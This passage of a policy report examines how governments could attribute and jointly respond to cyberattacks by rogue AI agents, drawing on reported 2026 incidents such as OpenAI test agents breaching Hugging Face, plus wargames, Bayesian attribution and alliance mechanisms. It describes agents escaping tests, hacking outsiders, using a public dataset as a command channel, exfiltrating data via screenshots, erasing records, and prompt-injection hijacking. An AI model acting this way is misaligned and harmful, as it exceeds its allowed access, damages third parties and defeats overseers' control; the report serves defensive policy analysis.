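The scenario also made it much too easy to identify the attacker, because the players learned after a week that rogue agents were responsible. In the Hugging Face case the answer also came about a week after the intrusion ended, but only because OpenAI recognised its own agents and said so. In the Medicare case it took almost three months. A real Principals Committee might spend weeks with evidence that pointed to an agent without proving it, while China denied involvement and some advisers did not believe the denial. Robot Insurgency skips this period of uncertainty, when officials would probably face the hardest decisions. The players were also likely to suspect an AI sooner than officials facing an unexplained blackout, because RAND calls the series "Day After AGI" exercises. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a contested term for AI that can match people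 at practically any intellectual task.

Everyone in the four RAND runs played an American, a limitation that matters most for questions about allies. When participants decided to cooperate with China, nobody played a Chinese official who could refuse, set conditions or accuse the United States of having built the agent. Nor did anyone represent an ally that wanted proof, or a host state that objected to having its data centres cut off. Participants thought international cooperation was vital, which suggests that Americans would want it, but the runs provide little evidence about whether other countries would agree to it.

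In June 2024, a US cybersecurity agency ran a four-hour simulation of an AI security incident with more than 50 experts from companies, the US government and other governments (Axios, *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). The agency did not reveal the scenario, so outsiders can learn little from the exercise. Ma and Ummettala (2026), in a policy brief for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, urge NATO to expand exercises on joint infrastructure failures and to include Australia, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. They are concerned about Russian and Chinese attacks, but teams from several governments could just as well practise responding to a rogue agent.

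A more hostile criticism is that such scenarios serve to persuade. Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that AI companies have begun rehearsing for the day after a disaster. In a reply, *The Day After 2* (2026), the cybersecurity scholar Sean Lawson argues that frightening scenarios have often served their authors' interests, and that news media then treat the scenarios as evidence of the threat. He traces the format to RAND, which published a study in 1996 imagining devastating Iranian cyberattacks. He writes that in the actual war with Iran, cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

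Lawson is criticizing the companies, and he accepts that planning for disasters is worthwhile. RAND does not sell AI, though its funders for this work include donors who have long supported research on AI risk (RAND says they have no influence on its findings). His warning applies to anyone who cites Robot Insurgency as a sign that such an attack is coming. RAND chose to build the scenario around a loss of control, so its blaming agents in turn two is not evidence of how likely they are to cause a real attack. Rich Girven of RAND, writing about 52 runs across nine scenarios, likewise describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness".

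This criticism applies less to the conflict between the three responses than to the other findings, because the conflict depends on what each response would require of China, not on how likely the attack is. Smith and colleagues planned further runs in which players might be able to trace the attack quickly. Those runs would test whether faster attribution makes the choice easier, though adding a team to play Beijing would be a harder test.

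## How can governments tell who or what was behind the attack?

Unlike the players in RAND's exercise, a real government would have to work out who or what had attacked it and decide how sure it needed to be before naming anyone. Investigators have long experience of identifying human attackers, but several of their usual clues are missing when the attacker is an AI agent that improvises.

### How investigators identify human attackers

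Investigators usually start with infrastructure, meaning the servers, web addresses and accounts the attacker used. Somebody rented those servers, and busy groups of hackers tend to reuse them. Next, investigators compare the attacker's tools with those from older intrusions. Good malicious software takes a long time to write, so groups reuse it, and a shared fragment of code can link two attacks. Groups also have habits, such as the hours they work and the organisations they target.

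None of this shows who gave the order. To find that out, governments rely on intelligence from intercepted messages, informants, or access to the attackers' computers. Dutch journalists reported in 2018 that their country's intelligence service had broken into a Russian hacking group's network and watched its members through a security camera. Few governments get evidence that good, and those that do seldom want to publish it.

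Attackers know how investigators work and sometimes plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces that imitated North Korean hackers' tools. Britain and the United States later blamed Russian military intelligence.

### Which clues fail when an agent improvises

The agents that attacked Hugging Face used almost no infrastructure of their own. According to OpenAI's technical report, they logged in with other people's leaked credentials and kept stolen material in a stranger's account on a storage service. They controlled the captured servers through a public dataset on Hugging Face, which a script checked every five seconds for new commands. An investigator who followed this trail would mostly have reached innocent companies, including Hugging Face.

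The agents' tools would not have helped much either, because the agents wrote them on the spot or combined public services in unusual ways. In one case, an agent got a website-screenshot service to open a page containing the agent's code, then read the stolen data off the screenshot. An archive of past attacks is unlikely to contain a match for this technique.

An AI agent has no working hours or native language to help investigators trace an attack, and its choice of target may depend on a task that nobody outside the company has seen. There is also no order for spies to intercept. A spy agency with an excellent source in Beijing would hear nothing in advance about an attack by a Chinese company's rogue agent, and would then have to decide whether the source had missed an order.

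But agents do have other habits. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) studied tens of thousands of requests that agents had apparently sent through a public service for checking suspicious web addresses, in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*. On March 6, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics requested them directly, then tried a service that converts web pages to text, and finally put a small program into a web address. Thousands of later requests used the same trick. These requests went to many of the same data sources as a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed were its own, and they dropped off on the same day as that group's activity.

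The researchers used overlaps like these to tie two of three attempted hacks to OpenAI's agents, including one on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. On the day they published, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were involved in what was probably the Australian incident, so the method seems to have worked at least once.

Recognising that an AI agent carried out an attack does not show whether a person directed it, because people also use agents to attack. Hugging Face could tell from the thousands of rapid actions that it was dealing with an autonomous system. On July 16 it still mentioned only two possibilities for the model, either a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had defeated or an unrestricted one that anyone could download. Both suggest a human attacker. Hugging Face did not mention the actual cause, which was a company's own test that had got out of control.

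### The records that would settle it

Other records could fill the gap, though each has weaknesses:

| Record | Who usually holds it | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Developer or operator | Which model ran, when, and what commands it issued | Logs may be incomplete, unread or altered |
| Account and payment records | Developer, operator or payment company | Who was using the agent | The account or card may be stolen |
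| Cloud records | Cloud provider | Who rented a server and what it connected to | The server may be one link in a longer chain |
| Instructions and recorded reasoning | Developer or operator | Whether anyone asked for the attack | Hidden instructions may be missing, and written reasoning may not reflect what drove the agent |

The instructions are probably the most useful of these for telling a rogue agent from a criminal's tool. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes a lucky case. An attacker was using a compromised server as a base, and its owner copied the attacker's working files before cleaning up. The files showed that a human had used Anthropic's Claude Code agent for most of the attacks and OpenAI's Codex for a few.

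Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, and its later *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives examples of the commands that agents ran. Those records show what the agents did on Hugging Face's servers, but only OpenAI had the record of what it had asked them to do.

A victim state may therefore need records from a private company in another country. Britain and Australia have agreements with the United States that let their investigators demand data directly from American companies, but only for serious crimes. Months after the Medicare breach, Australia was still working out whether anyone had committed a crime. A company in a hostile state might refuse. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, the developer may have no logs, because the operator can run the model on its own machines.

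Even a cooperative company can limit what outsiders learn. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the period that OpenAI set for Wijk and colleagues ended on July 13. It therefore excluded the following week, when OpenAI failed to recognise its own agents' work.

Victims can also have trouble analyzing the evidence they hold. When Hugging Face asked leading commercial models to analyze its attack logs, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack code. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. A government that plans to use AI to investigate attacks should have such a model ready beforehand.

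### How OpenAI missed its own agents

OpenAI had the logs but didn't know for days that its agents had attacked anyone. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) put the delay at "at least a week" from the first signs of trouble. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them. According to OpenAI's own later report, the company made the connection on July 20, nine days after the intrusion began and seven days after it ended, which is consistent with Reuters' account.

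The report also shows how many chances OpenAI had to notice:

- On June 27, a monitoring tool picked up agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to the ExploitGym hacking test and found agents using a software server as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data.
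- On July 19, another alert went off. It concerned agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face.
- On July 20, staff who were following up that alert found Hugging Face credentials in the storage account that the agents had used.

OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the same credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, and the match became convincing only when they combined it.

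The volume of data was part of the problem. People familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company often runs several tests at once and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. A developer's early denial that an agent was its own is therefore weak evidence, even if honest. If the FBI had asked OpenAI on July 17 whether its models were responsible, the company might well have said no in good faith.

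Hugging Face accepted OpenAI's explanation the day OpenAI made it public. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He turned out to be right that OpenAI hadn't planned the attack, but the outside investigators didn't publish their findings until five weeks later. A government deciding whether to accept an apology or respond with military force would want more evidence before accepting such an explanation.

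### The attempts on US and Canadian government websites

When no company comes forward, outsiders have to rely on public traces. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found two crude, unsuccessful hacking attempts in the records of Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive, as described in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*. Agents had used the archive to send requests to other sites, so those sites' logs would probably have shown the requests coming from Portugal.

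The American target was a Department of Education site with statistics on schools. On June 17, agents sent it more than 200,000 requests. They tried unusual values for the code that identifies a state, such as 0, -1 and 999, and then attempted an SQL injection, which inserts a database command into an ordinary request. The department said it had seen no effect on its services.

Two clues help to explain who sent the requests:

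- More than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai".
- Nearly all of those tagged requests asked for data that would answer one question in DeepSearchQA, a public test of web research that Google created. The question asks which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of racial harassment.

The tag is a reason to suspect OpenAI, though anyone can add those three letters to a web request. Forgery seems unlikely here because the requests came a month before the public heard of OpenAI's runaway agents, and a forger would have gained little by framing the company for looking up school statistics. Forgery will be harder to rule out in future cases because forgers will know what investigators look for.

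The test question explains what the agents were trying to do but not whose agents they were, because any company can run a public test. Transluce, the AI research group that published both of these studies, lists cases in *Incident Investigations*. In one, MiniMax, GLM and Grok models tried to get past website restrictions during public tests. In another, the model and operator are unknown.

The evidence in the Canadian case is weaker. On May 28 and June 9, the archive recorded 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, apparently for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of the requests carried attack code. The researchers found the tactics consistent with those of OpenAI's agents but would not confidently attribute the attempts to the company.

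Euronews' *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government* (2026) noted this uncertainty, but its summary blamed "rogue Google and OpenAI agents". According to the researchers' account of the American attempt, Google only wrote the test question. Euronews may have confused the company that wrote the test with whoever ran the agents. The mistake did little harm here, but in a crisis it could have led a minister to approach the wrong company or country.

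Public traces can also be incomplete. For *Rogue Agents Investigation* (2026), Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues spent 48 hours examining the Australian and related cases using only public data. They found that some of the agents' methods had erased records or made them inaccessible, so they could not rule out that the agents had accessed sensitive data.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Investigators have to combine clues that vary widely in quality. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how to weigh them. The numbers below are invented.

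Suppose state C has suffered a blackout. Before seeing any technical evidence, its analysts put the chance that a state was responsible at 0.5, criminals at 0.3 and a rogue agent at 0.2. These starting estimates are called priors. A developer in state A then reports that its logs match the attack.

The analysts estimate how likely such a match would be under each explanation. If a rogue agent carried out the attack, they put the chance at only 0.6 because a developer may overlook its own agent. If a state or criminals did it, they put the chance at 0.05 because a match could arise only through something like an error, a hijacking or a forgery.

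They multiply each prior by the matching likelihood:

- State: 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025
- Criminals: 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015
- Rogue agent: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

The three results add up to 0.16. Dividing each by that total gives a probability of 0.75 for a rogue agent, about 0.16 for a state and about 0.09 for criminals.

One log has made the least likely suspect the most likely. But the chance that a state attacked C is still nearly one in six. British intelligence analysts, who use a fixed scale of words for probabilities, would call that "highly unlikely", and a minister could easily take that to mean "no". If C wrongly treats the blackout as an accident, a hostile government will be free to try again. But retaliating against the suspected state would probably harm an innocent country. At these odds, retaliation would make sense only if the benefit of punishing a guilty state were more than five times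 the harm of striking an innocent one.

A compromise is difficult too, because, as the RAND players found, the best responses to a state and to a rogue agent get in each other's way. The analysts would do better to look for more evidence, and the result depends heavily on what they find:

| What C learns | State | Criminals | Rogue agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| The developer's log matches | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.75 |
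| A second, independent record also matches | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| The log matches, but hijacking is fairly common | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| The log matches, but the suspected state could easily forge it | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| The developer searches and finds no match | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.10 |

The second record, which might come from a cloud provider in state B, has the same likelihoods as the first. It helps this much only if it is independent of the first, because two files from the same developer could share an error.

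A match is much less informative if the agent may have been hijacked, because an outsider could have planted the instructions even though the log is genuine and the agent did carry out the attack. If the chance of a match is 0.3 when a state or criminals are responsible, a state becomes the leading suspect again. C would then need to search everything the agent had read for hidden instructions.

Because logs can be forged, a match can be evidence against the state. Suppose the government controls the developer and would produce a matching log with probability 0.6 if it had ordered the attack. A match then raises the probability that the state ordered the attack from 0.5 to 0.69, because a guilty government would want C to see such a log.

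A failed search only lowers the probability of a rogue agent from 0.2 to about 0.1, so it doesn't rule one out.

The result depends on the inputs, and there are too few past cases to estimate them well. The calculation also assumes that the list of suspects is complete. An analyst who gave a rogue agent a prior probability of zero could never conclude that one was responsible, however well the logs fit that explanation.

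### When allies accuse together

Governments often make political attributions jointly. Usually one government shares some of its intelligence, its allies' agencies assess it, and the governments that are convinced agree on a date and similar wording for their statements. This can take months. The NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine around the world in June 2017, but Britain and the United States did not publicly blame the Russian military until February 2018, when several allies joined them.

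No rule sets how certain a government must be before it accuses someone of an attack. A group of UN experts agreed in 2015 that states should substantiate their accusations, but Britain holds that no law obliges a government to publish its evidence. In practice, allies ask for more certainty before more serious responses. They may sign a critical statement on evidence they would not accept for sanctions, let alone for military force. Legal attribution is separate and has its own tests.

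Allies can also coordinate their public statements about an attack while differing in how firmly they assign blame. They did so in July 2021, in response to the hacking of Microsoft's Exchange email software. The United States said with a high degree of confidence that hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security were responsible. The European Union said only that the activity had come from Chinese territory, and NATO only acknowledged the accusations made by some of its members.

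Trade and fear of retaliation explain some of these differences, but allies can also disagree in good faith. Suppose an ally of C has long faced attacks from the suspected state and starts with prior probabilities of 0.8 for that state and 0.1 for each of the others. After seeing the same matching log, it still assigns the state a probability of 0.38, more than twice C's figure. The two governments could argue for weeks about the log when their disagreement is about the suspected state's past behaviour. An ally that cannot see the underlying intelligence has another reason to hold back.

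Rogue agents add a conflict of interest. The home state may be the ally best placed to obtain the developer's records, but it could face embarrassment or compensation claims if those records match. It might be slow to look, or might prefer the theory that a foreign adversary hijacked the agent. C's other allies would therefore be wise to ask for the records as well as the home state's summary of them.

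### Could a state falsely blame a rogue agent?

If governments accept that agents sometimes attack without orders, a state that ordered an attack can blame a rogue agent. States already use similar excuses. NotPetya looked like ransomware, which criminals use to extort money. In 2017, President Putin suggested that "patriotically minded" Russians might be hacking on their own initiative. A rogue agent could be an even better excuse, because investigators would have no hacker to find and question, and because the incidents of 2026 make the story believable.

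A government that blames a rogue agent, however, admits that the attack came from its own company or territory, and invites demands to stop the agent and open the records. It might prefer to deny everything, so it would be most tempted to blame an agent after investigators had already traced the attack to its territory.

C should therefore test the claim, ideally by checking whether the developer's records match evidence that the accused government could not have controlled. In the Hugging Face case, the victim had recorded the stolen credentials, the storage account and the server name in its own investigation, so OpenAI could not have invented the connection afterwards. A forged log would have to match the victim's records, and those of any cloud companies along the route, to the second.

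Investigators could also rerun the agent from the same starting point, as Anthropic and AISI did with Mythos 5. The developer's account becomes more plausible if the model repeatedly attacks when given the harmless task that the developer describes. If it never does, the developer would need to explain why, although agents don't behave identically on every run and a rare failure might not recur. Investigators would need the model used in the attack, since a guilty government could supply a different one that it had trained to misbehave.

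What an agent does, and when, may help show who or what was behind the attack. Breaking into a website for school statistics, or hunting for hints about how a test is scored, makes little sense for a spy. Cutting C's power an hour before another country's troops cross the border is harder to explain as an accident. A government could choose a less revealing target, but it would lose some of the attack's military benefit.

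Even an innocent government might refuse to show its records, because they contain trade secrets or reveal weaknesses that other attackers could use. But a government with these concerns could still let inspectors from a country that both sides trust examine the records on site. If it refuses that too, its excuse deserves much less weight.

A government's role is hardest to detect when it gives an agent a vague hostile goal, removes its safeguards and lets it choose the targets. The agent's logs would be genuine but would contain no order to attack the victim. Investigators would have to find out who set the goal and who decided to remove the safeguards.

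## How could allies, international bodies and rival powers coordinate a response?

Suppose state C has good reason to think that a rogue agent cut the country's power and is still running on rented servers in state B. C's engineers can restart the grid themselves, but to stop the agent they need help from people in at least two other countries and need to know whom to call.

### The first days

Five jobs are urgent:

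- warning other likely victims, since an agent that has found a flaw in C's grid software can use it against every grid that runs the same software;
- passing round technical indicators, meaning the internet addresses, stolen passwords and patterns of activity by which defenders can recognise the agent on their own networks;
- getting access to the model and its logs, which the company in A holds;
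- shutting down servers in several countries at roughly the same time, so that no copy outlives the others;
- agreeing on what to tell the public before some minister blames the wrong country.

These jobs conflict. Switching off a server erases its working memory, so investigators will want to copy the memory first, while engineers will want the machine off immediately. A public warning reaches small companies that governments wouldn't contact directly, but an agent with a web browser can read it too. Shutting down far more than the infected machines also causes damage. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns in its framework for handling AI incidents that people may resort to "excessive system-wide suspension" if they cannot see why a system acted or control what it does next.

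Much of the debate about AI incidents concerns reporting, which is slower than response. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes the two in the slides of *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting and Incident Response*. In incident reporting, a company formally notifies an authority afterwards, within a set period. Incident response happens in real time, and information has to flow in several directions at once. Australia's complaint about the Medicare breach was mostly about late reporting, whereas state C needs a response. Almost a year before the Hugging Face intrusion, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), made the case for emergency protocols for this kind of response.

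If the agent rents its servers in B from an American cloud company, the quickest way to shut it down may be for the company to suspend the account from its headquarters, without involving B's government. The company's terms of service almost certainly allow this. Governments become necessary when the provider is local and doesn't respond, or when the agent is running on machines that belong to many different people. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, gained more than 1.5 million agent accounts within days of its launch in January 2026, with only about 17,000 people behind them. If something went wrong across that many agents, no cyber agency could contact all 17,000 people within a few hours.

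### The Five Eyes and other working-level channels

C would probably first contact another country's cyber agency. If C belongs to the Five Eyes, its agency already exchanges threat data routinely with the other four countries, without needing a minister to approve each message. The main restriction is that the agency that supplied a piece of intelligence decides who else may see it, so C could receive a warning that it isn't allowed to pass on to B.

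The partnership has published advice on AI agents but has not dealt with them in an emergency. On May 1, 2026, six agencies from the five countries published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, according to CISA (2026), the American civilian cybersecurity agency. The guidance, as posted by the Australian Signals Directorate, tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also covers agents that go wrong by themselves. An agent told to keep a system running as much as possible, for example, might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.

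The agencies' passage headed "Rogue agents" describes an agent that an outsider has compromised, perhaps with stolen credentials or poisoned data, and that then misleads other agents until the misbehaviour becomes "difficult to attribute and contain". It doesn't cover an agent that acts without an outsider's help, like the one that broke into the Medicare portal seven weeks after the agencies published it.

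The guidance had a more basic limit in that case, because its recommendations are mainly for organisations that build or install agents, and Services Australia had not installed the agent that got into its server. Australia's cyber centre addressed this gap on its own after the prime minister made the breach public. White reports in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* that the centre warned organisations that agents might take actions nobody had prompted, and urged them to strengthen their login checks, update their systems and improve their incident response plans. Any organisation with a website can use that advice, even if it has no agents of its own.

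Police have a separate channel for evidence. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires its parties, which include the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan and most EU countries, to keep a contact point open day and night. One party can ask another to preserve computer data before anyone deletes it, so C could ask B to preserve a server's records before the two countries settle who may read them. This works only if B is a party, and China and Russia are not. C also has to be investigating a crime, and it may not know whether anyone committed one.

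### What US agencies ask of AI companies

Most of the known rogue agents have belonged to American companies, so the harm to an ally may depend on what those companies do in the first hours. On October 16, 2026, the US standards agency NIST, the electronic intelligence agency NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). By then Google had joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in admitting that its models had escaped from tests and hacked outsiders, Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. He calls the document, which is voluntary, the US government's most detailed guidance on securing such tests.

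The ten practices follow the course of an incident:

| Stage | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls; 2. get staff and procedures ready |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. check and protect the monitors themselves |
| Respond | 5. Collect and analyse evidence; 6. shut down the unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting the agents |
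| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. notify government; 10. share information publicly |

Several of the detailed recommendations seem to address what went wrong in July. The agencies advise companies to limit communication between agents to intended channels, expect agents to find misconfigurations often, and be able to cut an agent off quickly. They also advise paying particular attention to any route by which an agent could copy a model's weights. Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that the leading companies rely almost entirely on AI systems for this, so following the advice would mean a large change.

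Two recommendations would be especially useful to a foreign government. One is that companies set up a channel for reports from affected third parties, which would give C's engineers somewhere to send their evidence. The other is that senior executives take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks, so that an ally that wants an agent stopped would know which executives to contact.

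The agencies apply the practices to what they call an "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that bypass its operator's controls and that nobody told it to take. SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for advanced AI. If an outsider hijacks the agent through prompt injection, the agencies count its actions as instructed, so the hijacking is not a control incident. This distinction is reasonable for classifying cases afterwards, but in the first hours a company often won't know which kind it has, so it makes sense to follow the same steps for both.

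The definition covers incidents whether or not they affect "an external party", and it neither singles out nor excludes foreign victims. A foreign ministry whose server an agent has entered is clearly an affected party under practice 8. But the title of practice 9, "Notify Government", does not specify which government. If a company notifies only the US government, C will hear about the attack when the US government chooses to tell it.

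In a TechRadar commentary, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) complains that the playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The complaint has some force, if only because the playbook is voluntary and C cannot insist on a practice that the company was free to ignore. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test agents. NSA (2026) strongly encouraged every organisation that uses advanced AI to adopt the practices, but even that advice leaves out victims who never used the agent that attacked them.

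In November, NIST published findings from a workshop in May with more than 400 participants. The plans for further work in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) include better sharing of information about incidents and a clearer division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users, but foreign governments are not on that list.

### NATO

If A and C both belong to NATO, C can invoke Article 4 of the alliance's treaty, under which members consult whenever one of them considers its security threatened. C does not need the other members' approval. Poland and Estonia both invoked it in September 2025, after Russian drones and fighter jets entered their airspace. Article 4 only commits the allies to talk, but talks would help C considerably because A's ambassador would have to explain to the other allies in person what A was doing about its company. Any joint statement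 afterwards would need A's consent, since NATO decides by consensus.

Article 5, NATO's collective defence clause, treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. Each ally then takes "such action as it deems necessary", which might mean sending troops, or generators and engineers. NATO has accepted since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5 and says it would decide case by case. Whether a blackout is serious enough to count as an armed attack is a separate legal question.

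The NATO allies have invoked Article 5 only once, and that precedent doesn't fit an attack by a rogue agent well. On September 12, 2001, they agreed that the previous day's attacks on the United States would fall under Article 5 if they had been "directed from abroad". They confirmed this three weeks later, after American officials had briefed them on al-Qaeda's role. The attacker therefore did not have to be a state, but somebody had directed the 2001 attacks, whereas nobody directed the attack in C's case. A cautious ally could hold up a decision for that reason. A would have good reason to join that ally, since it might not want NATO to call its company's accident an armed attack.

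C could get much of the practical help without invoking Article 5. When hackers linked to Iran disabled Albanian government services in 2022, Albania considered doing so but decided against it. American investigators and Microsoft helped it recover anyway. In 2023 NATO set up a system through which allies can offer one another help against serious cyberattacks.

How well the allies would work together under pressure is a separate question. *AI Is Outpacing NATO's Hybrid Defense Playbook* (Ma and Ummettala, FDD, 2026) describes a three-day exercise held in 2026 by a joint NATO-Ukraine centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland. Ukrainian specialists played attackers from a fictional hostile country. They simulated power cuts, floods and a banking failure in an invented state, and spread AI-generated messages telling its people that their government could not help them. NATO's teams successfully defended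 critical infrastructure in two of the three scenarios.

Some participants joined from their home countries, as they would in a real crisis, and struggled to coordinate their responses across time zones. Lieutenant Colonel Yvonne Rotter, who heads the German armed forces' digitalisation centre, said that ministries "work beside each other but not with each other". She also considered the Ukrainians faster, more creative and better at using AI.

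Those coordination problems would probably be the same whoever the attacker was, so the result also applies to a rogue agent. The propaganda applies less well, because an agent trying to find out how a test is scored has no reason to undermine trust in a government. A hostile state could still exploit a blackout it had not caused to run such a campaign, and the teams would then face two unrelated opponents.

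### The European Union

The EU's crisis plan has the advantage that it applies even when the attacker is unknown. Member states adopted the plan, usually called the Cyber Blueprint, in June 2025. It sets out who does what when a cyberattack overwhelms one country or hits several. National technical teams share indicators of the attack. Above them, senior cyber officials assess the damage and prepare options for politicians. In the most serious cases, the country that holds the EU's rotating presidency can bring together ambassadors, ministers and EU institutions. Member states can also call on a reserve of private security companies that the EU pays to stand by.

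The EU's cyber sanctions are poorly suited to an attack by a rogue agent. Since 2019 the EU has been able to freeze the assets of people and organisations responsible for serious cyberattacks and ban the people from entering. All member states must agree to impose sanctions, which they first did in July 2020 against people and organisations from Russia, China and North Korea. But the member states wrote in the founding decision that sanctions should focus on wilful attacks. An agent has no bank account to freeze, and a company whose agent escaped from a test did not wilfully attack anyone, even if it was careless. The sanctions would become useful if investigators found that a government was behind the agent.

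Two other provisions oblige EU members to help each other. The mutual assistance clause, Article 42(7) of the EU's founding treaty, requires all members to aid one that suffers "armed aggression" on its territory. France invoked the clause after the Paris terrorist attacks of 2015 and then arranged the help with each country separately. C would face the same argument as at NATO over whether an attack that nobody ordered is aggression.

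The solidarity clause, Article 222 of the companion treaty, seems a better choice. It covers terrorist attacks and any "natural or man-made disaster". A blackout caused by a company's software fits the second description, so nobody would have to settle what the agent was or who was to blame. The threshold is high, because C must show that the crisis clearly overwhelms its own resources. The help would also address only the consequences, such as hospitals without power, and would not stop the agent. The EU has not publicly used either clause, or its sanctions, in response to an agent's attack.

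The AI Act lets the European Commission demand information directly from developers that put general-purpose models on the European market. It is doubtful whether this power would cover an agent like the one in the Medicare case, because OpenAI used that model only internally.

### The United Nations

The UN matters most when B is outside every alliance to which C belongs.

The Security Council can in principle order states to act, but this takes nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from its five permanent members, which include the United States and China. If state A were either country, it could block a binding order to open its company's records or pay for the damage. C could still get a public hearing, because members cannot veto putting a subject on the Council's agenda.

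The Council has discussed AI since July 2023. It heard from the heads of three AI companies on September 23, 2026, the same day that Australia's prime minister, speaking nearby, announced the Medicare breach. According to White's account of the session, Sam Altman of OpenAI argued that governments should each write their own laws but agree on what good evidence, safeguards and oversight look like. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that managing the risks was "ultimately bigger than any one company". Clement Delangue of Hugging Face asked developers to be more open about breaches. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, also attended, and France proposed a framework of independent testing, transparency and clear rules on liability.

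These are ideas for preventing the next incident or settling claims after it. A government with a rogue agent in its power grid would get more immediate use from the UN's directory of cyber contacts, which opened in May 2024. Each participating state names a diplomat and a technical expert for others to contact in an emergency, and UN staff send test messages to check that they reply. More than 110 states had joined by the middle of 2025. C could look up B's technical contact and send the addresses of the servers within the hour, even if the two countries have little diplomatic contact.

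By custom, the contact in B should answer, but it has no duty to do more and may have no authority over a private data centre. Still, Services Australia's neglected mailbox showed how long a warning can be delayed when it goes to the wrong address, and the directory solves that problem with little effort. States use the directory to write to each other privately, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has used it about an AI agent.

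The UN's new permanent forum on cybersecurity, the Global Mechanism, now looks after the directory. States agreed in July 2025 to create it to succeed a series of temporary working groups. All UN members can take part, and they decide by consensus, which makes the forum far too slow to manage a crisis. It would be a good place to agree beforehand that the directory also covers attacks by AI agents and that governments should answer messages about them within a set number of hours, since few governments would have a reason to object.

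### The AI safety institutes

Staff at the government institutes that test AI models may be best able to predict what a rogue agent will do next. Nine countries and the EU launched a network of these institutes in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety".

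The network's members mostly compare methods. In a joint exercise in 2025, they tested AI agents in several languages for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and weaknesses in cybersecurity. The exercise was closer to the subject of this report than anything NATO or the EU has done, but it was research with no deadline. The network has no duty officer and cannot order a company to do anything. Its members can test unreleased models largely because developers let them.

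In an emergency, an institute could help most by rerunning the agent, as the British institute did with Mythos 5, and telling C's engineers which tricks to expect. It would need the model, so the company, and perhaps the government of A, would have to agree. It would also need to hear about the attack quickly. Australia's institute heard of the Medicare breach nine days after OpenAI's email, when it could already have been running tests for a week. At no cost, governments could give cyber agencies a standing instruction to phone their institute whenever they suspect an AI agent.

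### Depending on American companies

For most of the five urgent jobs, an ally needs something that an American company holds. An episode in June 2026 showed how quickly the US government can cut off access.

On June 12 Anthropic announced that the US government, citing national security, had ordered it to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. The company then disabled both models for every customer, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Presumably it had no quick way to check its users' nationality. The US Commerce Department withdrew the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), although Csernatoni and Pawlak's paper, which appeared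 on July 6, describes it as still in force. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

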